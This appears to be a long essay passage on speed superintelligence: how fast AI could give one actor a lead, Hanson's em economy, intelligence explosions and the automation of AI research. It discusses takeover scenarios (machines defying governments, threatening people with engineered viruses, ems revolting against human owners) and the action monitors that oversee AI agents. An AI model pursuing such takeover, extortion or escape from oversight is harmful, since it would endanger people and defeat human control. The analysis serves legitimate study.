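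### Why speed is easier to copy than judgment

A slower institution can often buy faster AI, and the price has fallen quickly. It can also check what it is buying, because a model's response speed is easy to measure. Better judgment is harder to buy because it is harder to identify. It might take years of business deals to discover whether a model has better judgment about them.

Much of a model's speed comes from hardware that can run other models too. Kimi K2.6, which anyone may download, generated text faster on Cerebras chips than OpenAI's advertised maximum for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that uses open models may therefore match the leader's speed even if its models are not as good.

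The lag in quality has also been short. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it estimated the average gap at about three months. The gap may have changed since then, and test scores are probably a better measure of how well a model answers questions than of how well it could run a company.

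A slower institution may be unable to buy the fastest system. Its maker may keep it for itself or supply only a few customers, and the specialized chips may run out. A buyer also gains little if it keeps its old routines. A company that installs a very fast model but still approves every decision at a weekly meeting will take about a week to make each decision.

Even a short lag may give the leader a great deal of thinking time. Suppose the follower is three months behind and needs another month to put its new system to work. In those four months, the leader gets about 17 subjective years at 50 times human speed, or about 333 years at a thousand times human speed.

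The leader can make full use of those years only on work that doesn't have to wait for anything. For a leader that thinks 50 times faster than a person, the table uses Amdahl's formula to show how long people would need to match four months of its work.

| Waiting share | Equivalent time at human speed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17 years |
| 1% | 11 years |
| 10% | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 8 months |

The lead gives a drug company that spends half its time waiting for trials about four extra months, but it could give a team looking for flaws in a rival's software more than a decade. These figures assume that rivals work at human speed, and the lead shrinks if the follower already has a fast system of its own. If that older system runs at 25 times human speed, the leader's advantage in thinking time falls from about 17 years to about eight.

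Once the follower reaches the same speed, it too can do 17 subjective years of work in four calendar months. The advantage the leader keeps depends on how it used its own 17 years. Competitors can copy a better product design as soon as it goes on sale, in far less time than the leader took to invent it. A secret list of software flaws stays useful until someone else finds them, and a patent may last twenty years.

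In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued online about how large a lead one project could gain over its rivals, an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson could not see how the first project to emulate a human brain could be much more than a year ahead of its nearest competitor, because information leaks. He thought humans left chimpanzees far behind mainly because chimpanzees could not copy them, while the first farmers and manufacturers had much smaller leads over neighbours who could copy them.

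Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He thought the atomic bomb project had been hard to keep secret from the Soviet Union because many of the project's scientists supported communism. A workforce copied from a few loyal people might leak far less.

Hanson's estimate is also less reassuring when the leader thinks quickly, since a one-year lead at 50 times human speed contains 50 subjective years. But James Miller, another contributor, expected the first emulation to be so expensive to run that it might need ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one. At that speed, a one-year lead would contain only about five weeks of thought. The leader would have to keep its secret until it had made the emulation fast and cheap, which would give competitors more time to learn how it works.

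### Holding what speed cannot take

An institution can often take its time if it owns the land, factory or licence that a faster rival needs. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, by the pseudonymous critic Fods12, lists what a machine would need before it could defy governments: computing centres, electricity, raw materials, factories, and lawyers to obtain permits. Fods12 expects building all this to take years or decades. Better construction machinery would not help at the start, because the machine would first have to build the factories to make that machinery.

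A reader suggested that a machine could start with a small package of proteins and grow self-copying devices that collected enough uranium from the sea for a million missiles within days. Another reader calculated how much seawater a single bomb would require. His figures imply about 1.9 cubic kilometres, though he made an arithmetical slip and got ten times as much. A million bombs would need the uranium from nearly half as much water as the Mediterranean holds, and people would notice an operation of that size.

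The first reader then pointed out that a machine could threaten people with engineered viruses, which need very little material. It is unclear whether a mind of ordinary talent could design them. Still, relying on assets is a good defence against a rival that needs them to build something, but a weaker one against a rival that wants only to destroy or extort, because it needs far fewer.

Owners can also keep an asset but lose its value. Licences to run a New York taxi sold for more than a million dollars in 2014 and lost most of that value after ride-hailing apps arrived. The licence holders kept their legal rights, but competitors found a way to sell rides without those licences. A fast rival could look for many such workarounds at once.

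A faster machine could also buy an asset for less than it is worth. If it studies a region's geological surveys for a subjective decade, it may know that a farm sits on a copper deposit before the farmer has any reason to suspect it. The farmer's right to refuse a sale won't protect him if he doesn't know what his land is worth. Requiring an independent valuation before every large sale would help if the valuer had access to similar tools.

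### Hanson's economy of many speeds

Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which slow owners live beside fast workers. The workers are ems, emulations of human brains that firms copy and rent. Over a wide range of speeds, running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, so employers buy only as much speed as a job needs. Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a human. Retired ems save money by running slowly.

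Managers run faster than the ems they supervise, because everyone else's work waits on their decisions. Suppose a manager has ten subordinates who each need six minutes of attention every hour. A manager who runs at their speed has no time for anything else, but one who runs four times as fast finishes in fifteen minutes, and nobody waits long for an answer.

In Hanson's em economy, humans can no longer earn a living because ems (emulated human brains) do the same work for less. Humans live on shares, land and pensions, and those who own none of these depend on insurance or charity. Hanson expects the economy to double in size about every month. If pension funds doubled only every two months, their human owners would become much richer but much less important. After a year, a fund would be 64 times larger, but its share of the economy would have fallen to a sixty-fourth of what it was.

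Hanson thinks ems would have reason to leave that property alone, because they would rely on the same laws and banks to protect their own property from one another. He had argued similarly in the 2008 debate that the leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but that self-interest would still discourage the powerful from destroying everyone else.

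Shulman argued that self-interest protects the weak only while trading with them or taxing them is profitable. Once machines do all the work, human labour may be worth less than the food needed to keep a person alive. When Hanson asked whether great inequality must end with the poor majority killing the rich few, Shulman replied that most genocides of the past century involved murdering and robbing an unusually prosperous minority, and slow human owners would be such a minority. Hanson thought that war was becoming rarer and that people who assume total war help bring it about.

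Shulman also doubted that Hanson's market of many competing firms would form. A project could copy a few people who shared its aims, test the copies' loyalty, and regularly restore them from earlier saved versions to keep their values from drifting. Millions of such workers could act as a cartel. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideological movements split, so he expected early ems to be too quarrelsome for that. In any case, Shulman thought a government that understood the technology would seize it from a private firm before the firm could sell any ems.

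Yudkowsky doubted that ems with ordinary human drives would put up with their position for more than a week of human time. At a thousand times human speed, a week contains about 19 subjective years, which is plenty of time to organize. People have often put up with bad governments for longer than that, so ems might not revolt in that time, but if they did, their owners might have little warning.

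If a human owner takes a day to approve a decision, an em thinking a thousand times faster waits the equivalent of nearly three years, so the owner would have to let a fast agent manage the property and check its work only occasionally. People already trust pension managers whose decisions they could not follow, because courts punish the ones who steal. In Hanson's scenario, humans keep their wealth if the courts of the em economy protect all owners alike. If ems could change the law to protect only their own property, human owners would lose that protection, possibly before most of them had heard of the change.

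### When each side is right

Early in the 2008 debate, Hanson listed factors that affect how far one competitor pulls ahead of the others. A leader gains more when success depends on a few crucial choices and when the first to seize a resource can defend it with little effort. It gains less when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they need one another's products.

In most ordinary business, speed seems easy to match. A law firm that drafts contracts in a day will lose some clients to one that drafts them in an hour, but the slower firm can buy the same software and keep its other clients while it learns to use it. It doesn't have to be exactly as fast, because few clients care whether a contract arrives in 50 minutes or 60. Wilks is right about the outcome here, though the slower firm may lose money for several months.

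Nearly matching a rival's speed helps little when a small lead wins the whole prize. On a stock exchange, a firm with 99% of the winner's speed can still lose nearly every race. Catching up also helps less if the leader has already done something lasting. A rival that copies a government's secret files still has them when the government gets the same tools four months later and becomes as fast.

The remaining cases depend on what the slower side did beforehand. A water company can fit its main pipe with a valve that opens only by hand, and a rival can't open it by studying the company's software, however long it spends. Companies usually have to make such changes before they know who the rival is, and a manager may find it hard to justify the expense. If the company waits until a fast rival appears, it has to find the money, choose a contractor and wait for the work, which gives the rival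 months of calendar time to look for another way in.

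## Using speed to build a better mind

A fast rival could also use its extra thinking time to improve itself. If Bostrom is right that a speed superintelligence could eventually build the other kinds of superintelligence, a machine that starts with judgment no better than ours might later surpass it. A slower institution would want to know how long that would take.

A collective superintelligence looks easier to reach, because software is easy to copy. But Greenblatt and Lifland's company could replace its fast researchers with millions of slow ones and still fall far short of Bostrom's definition. It would need far more chips or far more efficient software to meet that definition, and it would need discoveries to build a mind that thinks better.

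### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates two arguments that people often run together. One is the argument for an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.

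Chalmers's "speed explosion" starts from the regular doubling of computer speed. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips and need two years of work to double the chips' speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run on the new chips, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

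Chalmers regards a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent. A speed explosion alone would produce a mind that thinks much faster but no better. If there were only an intelligence explosion, each generation would think better than the last but might take just as long to build. He uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion.

The four-year calculation leaves out manufacturing. If every new chip spends three months in a factory, ten doublings take about six and a half years. After that, speed still doubles roughly every three months, or sixteenfold a year, if someone can keep re-equipping the factories that often. Software can improve without a new factory, so most of the recent work on the subject is about software.

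Good's argument also begins with a machine that is already smarter than people. A speed superintelligence is faster than people but no smarter, so its first improvement would have to come from the sort of research that human engineers do now, only faster. That seems possible in principle, since people of ordinary intelligence built the AI systems we have.

### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the effect of faster researchers by comparing three companies that have the same total computing power but different staff. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and none of its best people. AutomatedCorp represents a company that has handed its research to AI.

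| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

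The fifty years are subjective. In the real company that AutomatedCorp represents, AI researchers would do this work in one calendar year on ten million chips. They would work 50 times faster than people, a figure that includes the gains from working around the clock and coordinating better.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, with a larger increase in staff, so they expect it to speed up progress in algorithms at least tenfold. Their best guess is about twentyfold, which would fit a year of such progress into 18 days. Their comparison is meant to make people who think SlowCorp would be crippled, but AutomatedCorp would be only slightly quicker than NormalCorp, explain why slowing researchers down matters so much more than speeding them up.

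### How much of the gain comes from speed

AutomatedCorp has speed, numbers and talent, so the twentyfold estimate reflects more than speed. Adjusting the comparison can give a rough figure for speed alone.

Greenblatt and Lifland assume a parallelization exponent of 0.3 for the growth from 4,000 to 200,000 staff, so the extra staff are worth only about as much as making each researcher 3.2 times faster. Combined with the 50-fold speed-up, this gives AutomatedCorp about 160 times as much effective research labour. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, that power must be about 0.59 for 160 times the labour to give 20 times the progress. Speed alone then gives a tenfold gain in progress, and the extra staff double it.

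This leaves out talent. If an elite researcher is worth four ordinary ones working at the same speed, the gain from speed alone falls to about sixfold. If AutomatedCorp progresses only ten times as fast as NormalCorp, speed contributes a factor of four to six. The calculation is crude, but speed is the largest contributor each time, mainly because extra workers add so little at this scale. A company with staff no better than NormalCorp's, but 50 times faster, might therefore make several years of progress in one year.

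### Would speeding up help as much as slowing down hurts?

In any production process, losing an essential input can hurt more than gaining extra helps. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, while a hundred times the usual water would add little to the harvest. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this objection matters much here. They see no reason to think that today's mix of people and chips is specially balanced, because the computing power available to AI researchers grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025. AI companies also can't hire much faster employees, so nobody knows how much such employees would help.

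They concede that people might do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week, because starting a project takes time. Giving SlowCorp two weeks would correct for that. One year may likewise yield less than a fiftieth of the work of fifty years, but they expect the effect to be worse for the week. They also accept that losing the best researchers may hurt more than raising everyone else to the best researchers' level helps.

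Their most general reply is to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. When these aliens compare the three companies, the step up from NormalCorp looks to them the way the step up from SlowCorp looks to us. Without direct evidence about where the benefits of faster thinking run out, we can't be sure that we aren't in the aliens' position.

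The example of the aliens makes it implausible that the benefits of speed stop exactly at human speed, but it doesn't show that every fifty-fold increase is worth the same. Suppose a researcher spends 5% of their time waiting for results. By Amdahl's law, making the researcher 50 times slower makes the project take about 48 times as long, while making the researcher 50 times faster speeds it up only 14-fold. A company that sees its own research this way could reasonably expect SlowCorp to be hopelessly slow and AutomatedCorp to be much less than 50 times as fast.

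### Too few large experiments

Computing power is the most obvious limit on a fast researcher. AutomatedCorp has no more of it than NormalCorp, and uses a fifth of it to run its researchers. In the essay, training a model as good as GPT-4 would by then take about 15,000 H100-hours, or 5 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. At the same rate, a run of 10^28 operations, the size that Greenblatt and Lifland imagine for training the automated researchers, would take about 340,000 H100-years. The remaining four-fifths of the company's computing power would be enough for about 23 of these runs in its year, or one for every 8,700 researchers. Alternatively, the company could do about 23,000 runs a thousand times smaller.

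One commenter on the essay argued that the number of experiments near the largest scale matters more than total computing power. He thought that if experiments had been capped at their 2012 size, extra chips would probably have stopped helping. He also doubted that anyone could have worked out how to build today's reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, an early language model that was too weak to show whether such methods worked. Another reader, who had not worked at an AI company, said that many published ideas work at a small scale but fail at a large one. He guessed that companies test new methods at no less than about a hundredth of the final size.

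One answer was that the automated researchers could aim for a smaller final model, trained with about 10^25 operations, and run many experiments near that size. They would give up a thousandfold increase in training computation, worth a little over four years of progress in algorithms. They would make that up in about two and a half months at twenty times the normal pace, or about eight months at six times. The reader who had raised the objection agreed that this strategy was plausible. Another answer was that if researchers could learn nothing about large models from small experiments, most past progress would be useless for future AI, yet developers still use the transformer, a network design from 2017.

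A fast mind with ordinary judgment is well suited to some of the work around experiments. It can check every line of code before a run begins, watch the results continuously, and stop a failing run within seconds. Choosing which of a thousand possible runs should get the chips is harder. A reader with a similar picture of AI research suspected that the benefit of thinking longer between experiments falls off steeply, because researchers acquire good taste mostly by seeing how experiments turn out. If he is right, a faster researcher acquires taste no faster than the chips produce results.

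Another objection is that SlowCorp is worse off than a slow company would be in practice. It has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and ordinary training runs take longer than the week it has. A reader pointed out that AI companies have organized their methods around the number of people and chips they have. In a world that had always been short of researchers, companies would have learned to finish training in a day and to leave much more of the routine testing to software. They would still be slower than today's companies, but not nearly as slow as SlowCorp. This weakens the guess of at least tenfold, because part of SlowCorp's handicap comes from using methods developed for different conditions. AutomatedCorp would also inherit badly suited methods, but it would have plenty of thinking time to replace them.

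### Whether the improvements would feed on themselves

A tenfold increase in pace does not have to last. Bostrom describes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows, in the formula quoted in *Superintelligence 6*, as

optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Faster thinking raises the top of the fraction. If the remaining improvements become harder to find, the bottom rises too.

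Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this contest by *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the hardware stayed the same. Better software would then let a company do more research with the same chips.

Suppose that doubling the quality of the software doubles the rate of research, and that the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take less than three and a half months. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so only three finish in the first year. In practice, progress would eventually slow even with a high *r*, because there is a limit to what a fixed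 set of chips can do.

Faster thinking shortens every step in this calculation but doesn't change *r*. If researchers had worked ten times faster in the last case, the first doubling would have taken three days, and the company would have completed six doublings in the year. Its software would have become 64 times better, compared with eight times better for the slower company. That is a large lead, but the faster company's progress would also soon slow.

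Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In one of their rougher cases, algorithms for very large problems improved by about 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer scientists grew by about 7%, which gives an *r* of 4. Across several fields, they settle on a range of about 1 to 4. Computing power was growing in all of those fields, which let researchers find easy improvements at each new scale, so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware.

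Measuring research effort by the number of researchers probably understates how much speed could help. If the parallelization exponent is below 1, past progress took less effective effort than the headcount suggests. With an exponent of 0.5, an *r* of 1 measured in people corresponds to an *r* of 2 measured in speed. However, the company would have to use its efficiency gains to make the AI think faster, and more efficient software more often makes it easier to run more copies than to speed up a single copy.

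Training time is another limit, since preparing a leading model can take months. Eth and Davidson suggest using some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If every run took 90% as long as the previous one and the first took two months, an unlimited number would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. They put the chance of one at 30% to 60% if AI takes over the research, hardware is fixed, and there are no social obstacles.

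*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy, where higher output funds more research. In its simple simulation, which fully automates software research and 5% of the work elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is physically impossible, so the result is best read as a sign that the model's feedback is stronger than its diminishing returns.

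Experts who meet to discuss these models do not converge. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported on a workshop held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off much sooner. Toner and colleagues traced the disagreement to different pictures of how research works:

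- AI does a growing share of the research, and the gains in productivity compound from perhaps 20% to a thousandfold.
- AI does a growing share, but each improvement takes so much more effort that progress levels off early.
- AI speeds up some tasks and the remaining ones set the pace.
- Every time AI takes over a task, further progress turns out to require something new from people.

Evidence gathered as AI develops may not show which picture is right. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a lasting bottleneck, while an optimist sees poor software tools that somebody will soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, the optimist sees acceleration, but the sceptic suspects those tasks were the easy ones to define and check.

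### What companies measured in 2026

The most direct figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. It rates work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that it led or collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

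Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, such as internal messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the figures.

Even an accurate measure of the share of work done by AI is a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. If AI had done 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly, the work would have taken about three-quarters as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger if supervised agents also help with the other 74%, or smaller if they mostly do extra work that nobody would have bothered with before.

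Speed in this report's sense probably explains little of the rise from 1% to 26% in six months. Standard services generate text at similar speeds from one model to the next, while newer models can take on longer and less clearly defined tasks. The number of agents also matters a great deal, and about 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August.

Safety checks already limit how fast those agents could go. A monitoring program reviews each action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and it analysed more than a billion decisions in August. If these came from the 30,000 agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds. A three-second check would then take nearly 4% of an agent's time, so faster thinking could make the agent at most about 27 times faster unless the monitor also sped up. Human checks take longer. According to The Next Web's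 *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that human code review had become its bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

Toner and colleagues quote OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier stage, an automated research intern that handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the intern's priorities.

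Asking employees how much faster AI makes them is an unreliable substitute for measuring it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The review also criticizes the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of the work.

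Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether the existing gains are large enough to sustain themselves. They call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if AI speeds up AI progress without any growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. Two feedback loops decide whether that happens. Existing software can make further improvements easier or harder to find. Better software also makes models more capable, and more capable models find improvements faster. In the simplest version of the theory, progress accelerates if

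*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the percentage change in the rate of software improvement when software gets 1% better, *b* is the percentage change in a model's capability from the same 1%, and *c* is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when capability rises by 1%. As an illustration, if *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If *c* rises to 1.3, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates.

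The same condition explains why an AI that only thinks faster might not set off an explosion. Making every researcher ten times faster once would raise the rate of improvement but leave *a*, *b* and *c* unchanged. Speed contributes to the feedback loop only if each new generation of software makes researchers faster again.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raised AI researchers' productivity by at least 15%. Based on how much AI companies say their engineers have gained, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since companies introduced coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 for a 15% gain. They conclude that AI progress is not yet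 sustaining its own acceleration, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

The 9% figure has the same weaknesses as the companies' reports, and Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration tentative. In a METR research note (2026), two of them say the link from more capable models to faster progress in algorithms is the most uncertain part. They think the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks isn't overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

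*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation, and when it is below one, the effect dies away. Outsiders may not notice when the number passes one, because this can happen before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast while the number stays below one, for example because companies are buying more chips.

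### Better at research, or better at everything

Even if a fast machine's successors kept improving at AI research, they might not get better at much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding ways to train AI more efficiently, from the broad ones that matter elsewhere in the economy. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants found it obvious that a system good enough to do AI research would do well at most other things, while others expected it to need costly data and practice in each new field.

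Toner and colleagues identify two facts that would help decide the question: how much data a new system needs before it can do an unfamiliar job well, and how often the job requires trial and error in the real world. A system that can learn surgery from a few hundred recordings is far closer to quality superintelligence than one that needs a million operations.

A mind with ordinary judgment that tries to build a better one may find it hardest to recognize when it has succeeded. It can score a successor's programs and proofs overnight, but it can't score as quickly how well the successor judges whether a hostile government is bluffing. Past crises would be poor tests for candidates that had read about them, because they would already know the outcomes, and new crises might provide one or two useful results a year.
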